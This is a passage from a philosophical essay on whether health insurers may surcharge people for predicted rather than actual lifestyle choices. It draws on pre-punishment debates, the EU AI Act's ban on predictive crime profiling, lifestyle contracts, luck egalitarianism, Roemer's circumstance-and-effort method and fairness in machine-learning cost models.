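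In 2007 Smilansky turned the debate towards free will. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Smilansky argued that compatibilists can't object to fining Algy early, because on their view he was never going to change his mind. Lake replies that people who reject compatibilism face the same problem. Even if nothing determines Algy's choice, a time traveller could come back and report it, and giving Algy a chance to change his mind would look just as pointless.

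Lake prefers two other objections. The first is that a punishment should make sense to the person being punished, and Algy can hardly find it reasonable to pay for a drive that is still up to him. The second is that an early fine works like a licence, because Algy can happily pay it and then speed, having already settled his debt. Lake doesn't object to stopping Algy from speeding, since that is prevention rather than punishment.

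Milevski points out that if an early penalty prevents the offence, for example by locking the person up, it can't be a punishment for that offence, because the offence never happens. Tomlin adds that before fining Algy for future speeding, Ben would need to know whether Algy would speed if fined and whether he would speed if not. Ben should issue the ticket only if Algy would speed in both cases.

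### From a fine to a premium

A premium doesn't have to express blame. Skiers buy lift passes before they ski and smokers pay tobacco tax before they smoke, and nobody thinks this presumes their guilt. Lake's point about licences even supports charging early. It is absurd to sell Algy permission to speed, but an insurer that charges extra to cover off-piste skiing is selling something rather like permission, and the skier who pays can go off-piste with a clear conscience.

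Unlike the skier, who asked for that cover, the night-shift worker never asked for permission to gain weight, and if she stays slim she gets nothing for her money. She is like someone billed for a lift pass because a model predicts they will take up skiing.

Suppose 100 people have the same prediction as her. Sixty become obese and cost 8,000 euros a year each, while the other 40 stay at their current weight and cost 3,000 each. The average is 6,000 euros (0.6 × 8,000 + 0.4 × 3,000), so the model's prediction is exactly right for the group. If the insurer adds 3,000 euros to every premium, the 40 together pay an extra 120,000 euros a year even though they never gained weight. If this were a punishment, New's argument wouldn't justify it, because he defended punishing only people who will in fact offend.

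Charging the night-shift workers differs from ordinary insurance, which the insurer might cite in its defence. Nineteen out of 20 skiers have no bad fall this year and still pay, but they all went skiing and took the risk they were charged for. Only the result was uncertain. With the night-shift workers, the conduct itself is uncertain, so the insurer charges some people for choices they never make. Cappelen and Norheim's reason for charging before the outcome is that people who make the same choice should pay the same, which doesn't support charging people for a choice they never make.

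Smilansky's objection also survives without blame. If the insurer's reason for charging the worker is that she will choose to eat badly, it has taken her money before she has had a chance to choose otherwise. And waiting costs the insurer much less than it costs Ben. Algy is about to leave the country, but an insurer that sells one-year policies can look at the worker again in 12 months. (It would have a better case if it had to fix her price for 30 years.)

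Tomlin's two futures also raise a problem for the surcharge. An insurer may hope that the surcharge will frighten her into eating better. If it does, she has paid for conduct that the payment prevented. The insurer could refund her at the end of the year, but then it could have waited until that point to decide whether to charge her.

The insurer's one remaining good reply is that she is running a risk now, because her chance of costing 8,000 euros is 60 per cent today, whatever she goes on to do. This may be true, but it puts her in the same position as the applicant with high cholesterol. The insurer is then charging for expected cost and can no longer defend the surcharge by saying that people should pay for their own choices.

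### Judging her by other people

The night-shift worker may also complain that the insurer is judging her by what strangers did, since its model learned from earlier customers, some of whom ate badly while working nights. *Differences that make a difference* discusses a similar complaint from an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave work to raise children: "Don't judge me by my group!" It also observes that everybody profiles people, with or without a computer, so the complaint can't simply be that the insurer generalises.

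Courts face a version of this problem. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines Mrs Smith, who breaks both legs when she swerves to avoid a weaving taxi. She could see that it was a cab but not which company's. The town has two cab companies, and Red Cab runs six out of every ten cabs. A Red Cab driver therefore probably caused the accident, but it seems wrong to make the company pay on that evidence alone. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson's explanation is that a verdict shouldn't be correct just by luck. If a witness had seen a red cab, the cab's colour would have caused the testimony. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such connection with the accident.

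Whether a better model would help depends on what it means to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues, roughly, that it means using all the relevant information we can reasonably get, including statistics. On this view, the worker should want a finer prediction. If the insurer learns that she cycles to work and has kept the same weight for ten years, its estimate may fall from 6,000 euros to 3,500, and it will have treated her more as an individual by using this information.

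Benjamin Eidelson thinks we should give proper weight to how a person has shaped her own life, and should not treat her future choices as though they weren't hers to make. Ten years of cycling is evidence of how she has shaped her life, but her postcode mostly isn't, even if it improves the prediction more. An insurer with a very accurate model might be tempted to treat her future choices as settled.

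On Thomson's view, extra accuracy doesn't help by itself. If Red Cab ran 95 of every 100 cabs, the court would still have no evidence connected with the crash. A nicotine test is connected with smoking because smoking produces the result, but next year's snacks can't have left a trace in this year's data. An insurer could at most find something that will lead to them, such as a plan the worker has already made.

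But unlike a court, which has to say who caused the crash, an insurer doesn't have to predict what the worker will eat. If it claims only that 60 in 100 people like her become obese, statistics are the right evidence for that. Thomson's worry applies when the insurer also says that the 3,000 euros is for *her* behaviour.

Treating people as individuals isn't enough to make a charge fair. If an insurer raises an applicant's premium because of a cholesterol test, the evidence comes from the applicant's own blood, but a luck egalitarian would still object to the surcharge. Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that a failure to treat people as individuals can't by itself explain what is wrong with stereotyping, because that explanation either misses cases or doesn't show why they are wrong.

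### The European ban on predicting crime

The European Union has a rule against judging people on predictions, but only for crime. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a criminal offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. It has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

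*Recital 42*, which explains the ban, begins with the presumption of innocence and says that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". Its examples of characteristics that can't justify suspicion on their own include place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the ban is likely to cover a system that a police department uses to score children partly on the risk scores of their siblings and friends. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the European Commission reads the law.

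The ban clearly doesn't cover an insurer that predicts obesity, since gaining weight is not a crime. The guidelines also exclude companies that profile customers in the ordinary course of business without aiming to predict a specific offence. They exclude predictions of administrative offences too, such as petty traffic violations, so a system that predicted Algy's speeding might be allowed.

Some of the reasons for the ban seem to apply to health costs too. The presumption of innocence doesn't apply, because the insurer isn't accusing the night-shift worker of anything. But the Commission says it left out administrative offences because prosecuting them generally intrudes less on people's rights. If the size of the burden matters, a 3,000-euro surcharge is worse than most traffic fines, and losing health cover may be worse than some criminal sentences. The demand to judge people on what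 they have actually done also makes sense without an accusation because, as Smilansky argues, people can still choose until they act.

A similar rule for lifestyle penalties would let an insurer charge customers for their behaviour only on the basis of verifiable facts about what they have done. The insurer could still surcharge the smoker and the skier, but not the night-shift worker. Having an employee review her file wouldn't change this, because it contains no record of her eating for the employee to verify. The Commission accepts something close to this rule for car insurance, where an insurer may raise the premium of a driver whose recorded driving is dangerous, if the increase is proportionate.

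The rule would not stop an insurer from charging the applicant with high cholesterol based on predicted cost, since that price doesn't depend on behaviour. An insurer could also try to avoid the rule by calling the worker's surcharge a charge for risk.

### Asking for a promise instead

In 2008, Eli Feiring proposed that a health service could ask patients to take on a duty for the future instead of asking whether they are to blame for being ill. Someone whose habits contributed to an illness would get the same priority as everybody else the first time they needed treatment. To keep equal priority afterwards, they would have to sign a *lifestyle contract*, attend follow-up appointments and reach a goal such as giving up smoking.

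Feng-Gu, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Intention-Based Lifestyle Contracts*, soften this by requiring only a sincere attempt, so a smoker who joined a programme and failed to quit might still have kept the contract. The promise would have to be achievable in the patient's circumstances, and the health service would have to provide support. They compare these conditions with Savulescu's "Golden Opportunity", which also requires that people know beforehand what happens if they turn the help down. Someone who refused or broke a contract would still have access to public care, but would get lower priority for related care later or perhaps owe a co-payment scaled to their income.

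A contract solves many of the problems with charging people based on a prediction. If the patient never tries, the health service can cite that failure, which came after a warning and an offer of help, instead of a prediction. The exact cause of the original illness also matters less, because a mistake about it would at first lead only to asking the patient to make a reasonable effort.

It is hard to tell whether somebody has tried. Feng-Gu and colleagues suggest looking at attendance at support groups, or a diary on the patient's phone, alongside readings from wearable devices. In one of their examples, a device might show that a patient forgets her medicine more often after night shifts, and she could then set reminders. Here the pattern helps her keep her promise, though an insurer could have used it to raise her premium.

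They put strict limits on monitoring. A device should record only the behaviour in the contract, its readings alone should not be enough to show that a patient has failed, and patients should be free to stop using it without a penalty. These limits protect patients, but they also let a patient who has started drinking again stop using the device. The doctor then has to go back to asking questions and judging the answers.

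Feng-Gu and colleagues surveyed 101 members of the public in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 81 who passed two attention checks. About 65 per cent agreed that patients who break several contracts should get lower priority, and 47 per cent agreed for a single broken contract. Forty-one per cent agreed that priority should depend on personal responsibility for the disease. Basing priority on broken contracts was therefore more popular than basing it on responsibility for the disease, but for a single broken contract the difference was about five people.

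Survey respondents also had to choose between patients. In one case, a smoker with blood clots was willing to take blood thinners, and a patient whose clots came from a genetic disorder was not. Half chose the smoker, 17 per cent chose the other patient, and the rest would toss a coin. Those who chose the smoker may support judging people on what they will do next, or they may have wanted to avoid wasting the treatment, since the smoker would get more out of it.

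In another case, only 27 per cent chose a patient who had caught hepatitis from a shared needle and agreed to monitoring, while 35 per cent chose one who had caught it from a contaminated transfusion and refused monitoring. Feng-Gu and colleagues suggest people may have felt that the health system owed the transfusion patient something, or may have held the other patient's drug use against them. Blame seems to matter to people even when they are asked about the future.

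Participants were lukewarm about the technology. On a five-point scale, a doctor asking about the patient's habits scored 4.21 as a way of checking a contract, while digital tracking scored 3.35, hardly more than no monitoring (3.28). 59 per cent thought that using such technology to hold people accountable would damage the relationship between doctor and patient. The sample was small and mostly female, and nobody in it had to live under a contract, so we can't infer from it how patients would feel after a year of being tracked through their phones.

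Another objection to contracts is that a patient who needs care can't freely refuse one. This is less worrying if people have a duty to look after their health anyway. Buyx (2008), in *Personal responsibility for health as a rationing criterion*, argues that members of a health system based on equal opportunity and solidarity can in principle be expected to behave responsibly. But even if she is right, someone has to decide how much to expect. Feng-Gu and colleagues say that the more hardship people face, the less a contract should require of them, so officials would have to measure hardship as well as effort.

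Offering such a contract to the night-shift worker would be a big step, because Feng-Gu and colleagues have in mind patients who are already ill and need scarce or very expensive treatment. They reject a proposal to offer contracts to everyone whose condition a healthier life could improve. Almost anybody could sleep more or move somewhere healthier, and people who already live fairly healthily would have to do more than duty requires. A model that looks for future illness in healthy customers would identify some change for nearly every one of them to promise.

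She may not want to hear the prediction. Braun (2025), in *How predictive medicine leads to solidarity gaps in health*, argues that people should be able to decline a health warning, and that patients should control how others use predictions about them. He thinks that passing such predictions to insurers would clearly break with the solidarity on which European health policy rests. But a contract is fair only if she knows what she is being asked to prevent, so the insurer can't fairly hold her to a prediction she may refuse to hear. And if refusing costs her 3,000 euros a year, she isn't really free to refuse.

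## How far health behaviour is chosen, and whether a model can tell

A luck egalitarian would let an insurer charge a smoker only for what he chose, and a fair lifestyle contract would demand less of people who have less room to change. Both require someone to work out how far a person's habits are up to them. Most of the evidence comes from comparing large groups, which is hard to apply to a single applicant.

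### Who smokes and who dies early

In the UK in 2023, 20.2 per cent of people in routine and manual jobs smoked, compared with 7.9 per cent of managers and professionals, according to the Office for National Statistics. Among unemployed people the figure was 19.7 per cent. (ASH's *Smoking Statistics Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) notes that the office has since reweighted its data for 2020 to 2023, so the exact percentages may have shifted.)

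The US Surgeon General has reported that nearly nine in ten adults who smoke daily had tried a cigarette by the age of 18. The applicant who began at 14 is therefore fairly typical, and an insurer that excused everyone who started as a minor would excuse most of its smokers.

In the mid-1960s more than 40 per cent of American adults smoked. By 2023 the rate was 10.8 per cent, and it fell to 9.9 per cent in 2024 (Agaku, 2026) and 1 in 11 in 2025 (Stobbe, 2026). Americans' willpower can't have grown enough in 60 years to explain a fall that large, so much of it presumably came from changes in prices, laws, advertising and public knowledge. But millions of smokers quit, so at least some of them must have had some control over their smoking.

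Researchers have also asked how much of the difference in death rates between rich and poor comes from habits like smoking. *Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality* (Stringhini, Dugravot and colleagues, 2011) compares two groups of employees. The analysis covered 9,771 London civil servants from the Whitehall II study, who were aged 35 to 55 when they joined it in the 1980s, and 17,760 staff of the French national gas and electricity company from the GAZEL study. Researchers asked both groups repeatedly about smoking, drinking, exercise and how often they ate fruit and vegetables.

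British civil servants in the lowest grades died at 1.62 times the rate of those in the highest, after adjustment for age and sex. Adjusting for the four habits as well reduced the ratio to 1.13. Behaviour therefore accounted for 75 per cent of the gap, measured by the logarithms of the ratios. At the French company the ratio fell only from 1.94 to 1.71, or 19 per cent on the same measure. The British estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 44 to 149 per cent, but that interval doesn't overlap with the French one, which runs from 13 to 29 per cent.

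The habits were about as deadly in France as in Britain, and smokers died at roughly twice the rate of non-smokers in both groups. But at the start, smoking was 19 percentage points more common in the lowest civil service grades than in the highest, and only 5 points more common among the French company's unskilled workers than among its managers. The link between a low-ranking job and unhealthy habits therefore depends a good deal on the country and the period. It also depends on the habit. Heavy drinking in Whitehall was more common in the highest grades than in the lowest, by 8 points at the start and 15 by the end, so a surcharge for it would have fallen most heavily on senior officials.

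Both groups were made up of people with stable jobs, so they left out many of the poorest. *Socioeconomic status and the 25 × 25 risk factors* (Stringhini, Carmeli and colleagues, 2017), a larger analysis from the LIFEPATH project, pooled 48 studies with 1.75 million participants in total from seven rich countries. About 310,000 of them died during an average follow-up of 13 years. Men in low-ranking occupations died at 1.42 times the rate of men in high-ranking ones, and for women the ratio was 1.34.

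In the studies with complete data, the ratio for both sexes together was 1.46. It fell to 1.26 when the researchers adjusted for smoking, heavy drinking, inactivity, obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure. Among people with none of these risk factors, it was also 1.26. So a steelworker with none of them still dies earlier, on average, than a manager with none of them.

Behaviour still matters. Between the ages of 40 and 85, smoking was associated with a loss of 4.8 years of life, compared with 2.1 years for a low-ranking occupation and 0.7 for obesity. But the causes are hard to separate, as Stringhini and colleagues acknowledge, because a low income can make people ill and illness can reduce their income. Their categories were also broad, so a person who smoked five cigarettes a day counted the same as one who smoked 40. Even after decades of data from Whitehall II, *Social inequalities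 in multimorbidity, frailty, disability, and transitions to mortality* (Dugravot, Fayosse and colleagues, 2019) still described the mechanisms behind these inequalities as unclear. All these studies counted deaths, which are a poor guide to medical costs.

The *social determinants of health* are the conditions in which people are born, live and work that shape their health and behaviour. According to the World Health Organization's *World report on social determinants of health equity, 2025*, these conditions matter more to health than genes, access to care or personal choices. People in the country with the highest life expectancy live on average 33 years longer than people in the country with the lowest, and some countries have gaps of decades between areas and social groups.

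Differences in carelessness can't explain a 33-year gap between countries, but that gap is little help in comparing an insurer's applicants, who live in the same country and often the same city. Ranking social conditions against personal choices is also odd, because conditions do part of their damage by changing what people choose. An insurer would need to know whether to attribute a cancer to conditions or choices, and this isn't clear if a stressful job led the person to smoke.

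### From the group to the person

Routine workers are two and a half times as likely to smoke as managers. Independent free choices alone would be unlikely to produce such a large difference, so something the workers didn't choose probably explains it.

About four in five routine workers don't smoke, so the higher smoking rate among them doesn't show that any particular worker had no choice. Suppose 20 out of 100 workers smoke, but only 8 would if they had grown up as the children of managers. In that sense, the other 12 smoke because of their circumstances. But the survey can't identify which 12 they are. Nor does it show that the 8 chose freely, since any of them might have had an alcoholic parent or a strong genetic tendency to addiction.

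Body weight raises the same problem. Its heritability is the share of the differences in weight between people that comes from genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation in weight were 0.75 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins, a simple estimate of heritability would be twice the difference, or 70 per cent. Actual twin studies of body mass index usually find a heritability between about 50 and 90 per cent.

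A heritability of 70 per cent means that genetic differences account for 70 per cent of the variation in weight within a population in its present surroundings. It doesn't divide one person's weight into genetic and chosen parts, so an insurer can't attribute 70 per cent of the night-shift worker's weight to her genes and bill her for the rest as her choice. If everybody ate the same food and took the same exercise, heritability would approach 100 per cent because nearly all the remaining differences in weight would be genetic, but nobody would have lost any control over their body. Some genes also work partly by making people hungrier, which affects what they decide to eat.

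### Levy on unequal self-control

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks we can nevertheless learn something about responsibility from the group evidence. In *Taking Responsibility for Responsibility* (2019), he accepts that ordinary people are often responsible for what they do, and that someone who knowingly puts costs on others for trivial reasons might deserve lower priority for care. He claims that society distributes the ability to make healthy choices, much as it distributes money, and that the people who need this ability most tend to have the least of it.

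He begins by noting that children from poorer families do worse on average at holding information in mind and resisting impulses. These differences appear before the children could be responsible for them. Part of the difference may be a sensible adaptation. A child in unreliable surroundings learns that a treat she puts off may never come, and she gets little practice at waiting. Chronic stress also impairs attention.

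Smoking and fatty food relieve stress in the short term, so they are more tempting to someone who is worried about the rent. Poorer people also tend to know less about the long-term effects of what they eat. According to Levy, they therefore face harder choices and have fewer resources for making them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one person meets 10 temptations a day and resists 95 per cent of them, so she gives in about once every two days. A second person meets 40 a day and resists 90 per cent, so he gives in four times a day. He gives in eight times as often as she does, although his self-control is only slightly worse.

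Levy argues that weak impulse control isn't a response to reasons, even if there is a good evolutionary explanation of why stress produces it. Someone may see that she has better reason to stop eating and still not be motivated enough to stop. This is Levy's answer to critics who might say that people who take what comfort they can get are responding rationally to their situation, and are therefore responsible.

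Another critic might object that the same people have enough self-control not to steal, so they should have enough to eat vegetables. Levy replies that people are rarely tempted to commit a serious crime, and that the high stakes help them control themselves when they are. Choosing lunch, by contrast, comes up every day and hardly matters on any one occasion. Most people who have been tired or drunk have eaten or smoked something they shouldn't, and we readily forgive them. Levy thinks many poorer people are routinely in a similar state.

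Levy accepts that his argument has an important limit, because many poor people have excellent self-control and some well-off people have very little. A disadvantaged smoker with good self-control and no unusual stress lacks the excuse that others in the group have, and might fairly bear responsibility. But he thinks there are too few such people to justify the expense of finding them. Psychologists can test impulse control, for example by asking people to press a button for some signals and hold back for others, but these tests detect differences between groups much more reliably than differences between individuals.

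People who find it harder to avoid unhealthy behaviour can still be choosing it. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* suggests that people have enough control over an action to be responsible for it if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Compulsions and irresistible desires remove that opportunity, and extreme difficulty can too, but many disadvantaged smokers face nothing close to this. It is also somewhat condescending to assume that a steelworker can't help smoking, when he may have thought about the risk and decided that he likes cigarettes.

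This reply shows that disadvantage doesn't excuse everybody. It leaves open how much an insurer may charge someone who could have stopped but found it three times as hard as the average member did. A rule based only on whether a person had enough control would charge him either in full or not at all. It might be fairer to compare him with people who faced the same difficulty.

### Ranking people against their own group

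The economist John Roemer proposed a way to do this in 1993. He divides the causes of an outcome into *circumstance*, for which society doesn't hold people responsible, and *effort*, for which it does. Effort here is a technical term that includes behaviour such as smoking. Society first decides democratically which facts count as circumstances. It then groups people with the same circumstances into a "type" and ranks the people within each type by what they did. People at the same rank in different types count as equally responsible.

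Roemer's best-known example compares a steelworker with a professor. Suppose the median steelworker has smoked for 30 years and the median professor for 8. Roemer would hold a steelworker and a professor who have each smoked for their group's median time equally responsible. He reasons that the typical amount of smoking among steelworkers is a fact about the group, for which no individual steelworker is responsible.

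Suppose each year of smoking adds 300 euros to a person's future medical costs. One way to set a price is for an insurer to charge each person for the years smoked by a professor who ranks as high among professors as that person does within their own type. The professor with 8 years and the steelworker with 30 are both in the middle of their types, so each pays 2,400 euros. This covers the professor's costs, while the pool covers the other 6,600 of the steelworker's 9,000. A professor who has smoked for 30 years is far above the middle of her type, so she pays the full 9,000.

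This method addresses Levy's worry without testing anybody's self-control. If stress makes it harder for steelworkers to quit, the whole group smokes for more years, but each man's rank within it stays roughly the same. The method still holds people partly responsible, since a steelworker who smokes much more than his workmates pays more than they do.

The philosopher Brian Barry objected that effort deserves credit wherever it comes from. Students who work hard because their families press them to have still worked hard, and he saw no reason to admire or reward them less. Similarly, a professor who never smoked because her parents would have been horrified still stayed away from cigarettes. Barry's view implies judging her by how much she smoked, rather than by how that compares with other professors.

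Barry seems right about credit and blame. We can admire the hard-working student without first asking how hard her parents pushed her. But an insurer decides who pays, and the distinction between attributability and substantive responsibility matters here too. The steelworker's 30 years of smoking may be entirely attributable to him, but the other members still have reason to share the cost because he had worse options than they did.

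A bigger difficulty for Roemer is deciding how finely to divide people. Some steelworkers had parents who smoked, some work nights, and some have genes that make nicotine more addictive. If the insurer ignores these facts, it treats their effects as effort and charges a man more when his genes lead him to smoke more than his workmates. If it takes account of all of them, the types shrink. A model with a thousand facts about each customer could put almost every customer in a type of one, with nobody to be ranked against. An insurer therefore can't use better data to find where circumstance stops and effort begins, and someone has to decide that before the ranking starts.

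Starting age, for example, could count as effort or as circumstance. The applicant who began at 14 has smoked for six years longer than a workmate of the same age who began at 20. If starting age counts as effort, those extra years move him up the ranking. If it counts as circumstance, the insurer compares him only with other people who started as children. His bill depends heavily on this decision, even though the data are the same either way.

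### Roemer's method in machine learning

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) adapts this idea to software that makes predictions about people. It gives the example of four job applicants. Of the two women, Alice has five years of education and Anna has three. Of the two men, Ben has seven and Bob has five. If fairness means that people with the same absolute effort should have the same prospects, Alice and Bob should do equally well. On Roemer's view, the employer compares each person with others of the same sex. Alice and Ben each rank first in their group, so they should have the same prospects, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice despite having spent as long in education.

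They then ask how a model's errors should be distributed across people. They separate the facts we may hold a person accountable for from those we may not, such as sex or postcode. They estimate what the person should get based only on the first group of facts, and subtract this from what the person actually gets. If a steelworker's behaviour justifies a surcharge of 2,400 euros and the insurer's model leads to one of 3,000, he is 600 euros worse off than he should be. The model is fair in Roemer's sense if, among people of the same rank, these gains and losses have the same distribution in every type.

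Heidari and colleagues also used this framework to show what more familiar fairness tests assume. One test, *equality of odds*, requires that among people with the same actual outcome, the model makes errors at the same rate for each group. They argue that this makes sense as a moral standard only if people with the same outcome are equally accountable for it. That assumption is false for medical costs. The skier and the applicant with high cholesterol might both cost 6,000 euros, and an insurer could satisfy the test while charging them the same.

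Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argued that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals don't conflict in principle, although researchers have published methods for trading one against the other. He argued that the two only seem to conflict because people leave their moral and factual assumptions unstated. He also pointed out that a model meant to be fair to individuals still generalises, because it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike. It will give two steelworkers with identical records the same result, even if one of them looks after a disabled child.

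None of this helps an insurer decide what a person is accountable for. Heidari and colleagues explicitly leave that decision to experts and the people affected, and assume they have made it before the software is built.

### Two demands that no formula can meet

Even if they had settled it and an insurer could measure both circumstance and effort perfectly, the insurer couldn't do everything that fairness seems to require.

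In a hypothetical example, four people each have a yearly cost, in thousands of euros, equal to their circumstance score multiplied by their risky effort score. Circumstance is 1 for people with ordinary cholesterol and 2 for people who inherited high cholesterol. Risky effort is 1 for non-smokers and 3 for smokers. With ordinary cholesterol, the non-smoker costs 1 and the smoker 3. With inherited high cholesterol, the non-smoker costs 2 and the smoker 6, for a total of 12 across all four people.

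One reasonable demand, which Cappelen and Norheim share, is that people who make the same effort should pay the same, so both smokers should get one price and both non-smokers another. A second is that people should bear the full cost of their own effort. Smoking adds 2 (from 1 to 3) for the person with ordinary cholesterol and 4 (from 2 to 6) for the person with high cholesterol, so the second demand requires the smoker's price to exceed the non-smoker's by 2 in one group and by 4 in the other. No set of prices can meet both demands, because the first requires that difference to be the same in both groups.

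The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Walter Bossert studied this conflict in general and described compromises that satisfy one demand completely and the other only in part. Two sets of prices that raise the necessary 12 show what each compromise gives up:

| Person | Cost | Same price for same effort | Full cost of own effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cholesterol, non-smoker | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary cholesterol, smoker | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
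| High cholesterol, non-smoker | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| High cholesterol, smoker | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Under the first set, both smokers pay 3,000 euros more than the non-smokers. The smoker with ordinary cholesterol could object that his habit adds only 2,000. Under the second, each smoker pays what smoking adds to their own cost, and the non-smokers share the cost of high cholesterol equally. But the woman with high cholesterol then pays 2,000 euros more than the other smoker for the same cigarettes, solely because of a gene.

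An insurer could meet the first smoker's objection by charging smokers 4,000 euros and non-smokers 2,000, which also raises 12,000. People who make the same effort still pay the same, and nobody pays more for smoking than it adds to their cost. But non-smokers now help to pay the extra cost that arises when smoking and high cholesterol combine, and the non-smoker with ordinary cholesterol pays double what he costs. This may be the best of the three options for somebody who cares most about not charging people for their genes, though it still favours some people with reasonable complaints over others.

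The conflict disappears if the effects of circumstance and effort on costs simply add up. If the four people cost 2,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 5,000 euros, smoking adds 2,000 euros in both groups, and the insurer can charge all smokers that much extra and share all other costs. Whether an insurer faces the conflict therefore depends partly on biology, and it is likely to come up often in health, where one risk tends to make another more dangerous. A more accurate model will measure the conflict more exactly but won't remove it.

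### Whether anyone can detect the choices

Real insurers are far from measuring effort perfectly. Cavallero, in *Health, luck and moral fallacies of the second best*, argues that this undermines the luck egalitarian case even in a society that is otherwise just. A tax can't reach many risky habits, because the state would have to intrude unacceptably on people's lives to find out who sits on the sofa, overeats, works too hard, drives while drowsy or has unsafe sex. A scheme that charges people for their choices will therefore burden the few whose risks are visible, such as smokers, while the rest go on passing their costs to everyone else.

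Cavallero uses the example of a town's water supply to dispute the claim that charging some risk-takers is better than charging none. Half the households use 1,000 gallons a day and half use 100, at a cost of one cent a gallon. Without meters, every household pays $5.50 a day. Engineers can fit meters only on the east side. If they do, heavy users there will pay $10 and light users $1, while everyone on the west side will still pay $5.50 (assuming the same mix of households on both sides).

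The meters make some people pay for what they use. They also make two heavy users, or two light ones, pay different amounts because of where they live. Cavallero thinks this second kind of unfairness should probably count for more, since everyone can now see who benefits and who loses. He accepts that this would change if nearly the whole town had meters, but he believes that in the United States undetectable risks cost much more than detectable ones.

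AI could change that balance. Watches record exercise and sleep, shops record what people buy, and phones record how fast they drive. If a model could use such data to detect most risky behaviour, this part of Cavallero's argument would be much weaker. It would still apply to people who own no watch and pay for their groceries in cash. An insurer that offered discounts to customers who shared their data would get data only from those who chose to share it.

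A model also often infers behaviour without observing it. Suppose 900 of an insurer's 10,000 members smoke, and a model flags 90 per cent of the smokers and 5 per cent of the non-smokers. It flags 810 smokers and 455 non-smokers, so more than a third of the people it flags don't smoke. A nicotine test could correct many of these mistakes, but no equivalent test shows whether someone chose to overwork.

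Even perfect detection of behaviour would not show whether the behaviour was voluntary. A model learns to predict costs by comparing its estimates with real bills. To learn to recognise free choices, it would need thousands of examples in which somebody already knew how free the choice had been. Hospitals and insurers have no such records. They could hire people to read case histories and rate how responsible each patient was, but the model would then learn to imitate the raters' opinions, including any prejudice against smokers or fat people.

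AI weakens one of Levy's practical objections, that taking detailed life histories would cost more than it saved, because software can now interview every applicant for very little money. But cheaper interviews wouldn't remove Shaw's worry about faked excuses, or fix a test of impulse control that gives the same person different results from week to week.

Cavallero has another argument, which holds however accurate detection becomes. He imagines a slave society in which slaves who smoke run up large medical bills. Someone proposes, as a first step towards justice, that the smokers work an extra hour a day to cover the cost. Even though the owners know exactly who smokes, the proposal is grotesque, because it makes people whom society has already wronged worse off in the name of fairness.

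No insurer's customers are slaves, and Cavallero grants that the example doesn't settle what to do in any actual society. He thinks it matters who would pay. Poorer people tend to have more unhealthy habits and less insurance, and an unexpected bill can ruin them. Where that is so, charging people for their choices adds to disadvantages that luck egalitarians themselves consider unjust. (The senior civil servants who drank too much are an exception, and he has much less of an objection to charging them.)

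### Having to explain oneself

An insurer could try to avoid this injustice by making allowances for hardship, but it would then need to find out about the hardship. Jonathan Wolff finds this kind of prying disrespectful. In *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998), he considers unemployment benefits that go only to people who can't find work through no fault of their own. When jobs are plentiful, a claimant has to convince an official that he has tried to find work and that nobody wants him. He may have to admit this to himself for the first time. Wolff calls this "shameful revelation", and thinks a society that demands it in order to be fair fails to treat its members with respect.

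A smoker who wanted a lower surcharge would be in much the same position. He would do best by showing that he had little education, a bad childhood and six failed attempts to quit. Paula, who bought unhealthy food because it was all she could afford, would have to show how poor she was. A proud applicant might pay the full surcharge to avoid the interview, and so pay more than someone in the same circumstances who was willing to talk.

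Software might spare people the embarrassment of telling an official, but that would not fully answer Wolff's objection. Many would find it easier to describe a failed attempt to stop drinking to a chatbot than to a clerk, and a model could adjust the price from existing data without anyone having to answer questions. But an insurer that gives a smoker a discount because its model rates his self-control as poor has still made a humiliating judgment about him, and has done so without his knowledge. He can't challenge a rating he doesn't know about, and to correct it he would have to supply the same private details.

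The objection is weaker where people have to reveal very little. Hardly anyone finds it humiliating to state on a form whether they smoke, and Roemer's method would need only applicants' years of smoking and the few facts that define their type. Applicants have to reveal much more when an insurer tries to find out why they in particular never managed to stop.

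## What a predicted cost measures

Even an insurer that doesn't ask applicants about their childhoods relies on the predicted cost of 6,000 euros. Whoever built the model had to choose which facts to include, which bills to predict, over what period, and how to measure errors, and each choice affects what the figure means.

### How a cost model is built

Most models start from claims, the bills that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies send to insurers. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (Morid and Liu Sheng, 2025) gives the example of an invented patient who sees two doctors and a pharmacist on the same day. Her insurer receives codes for her diagnoses, procedures and medicines, and the amounts charged. The claims don't show the order of her visits or whether one doctor referred her to the other.

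Insurance claims rarely show a person's habits. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) compared 42 models for the US Society of Actuaries, and none used lifestyle information. Such a model can predict a smoker's cost from his bronchitis and his blood-pressure tablets without any record that he smokes.

The builder then picks a target, usually the total spent on a person's care in a year. Software searches past records for the weights that bring its estimates closest to the real bills. In the simplest models, each weight is an amount of money, and a person's estimate is the sum of the weights that apply to them. An estimate might include 1,500 euros for age and sex, 2,500 for diabetes and 2,000 for asthma, for a total of 6,000. Newer models also use the timing of events. Flonner (2026), in *Neural Marked Point Processes for Health Insurance Claims*, trained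 one on each person's sequence of hospital stays, appointments and prescriptions.

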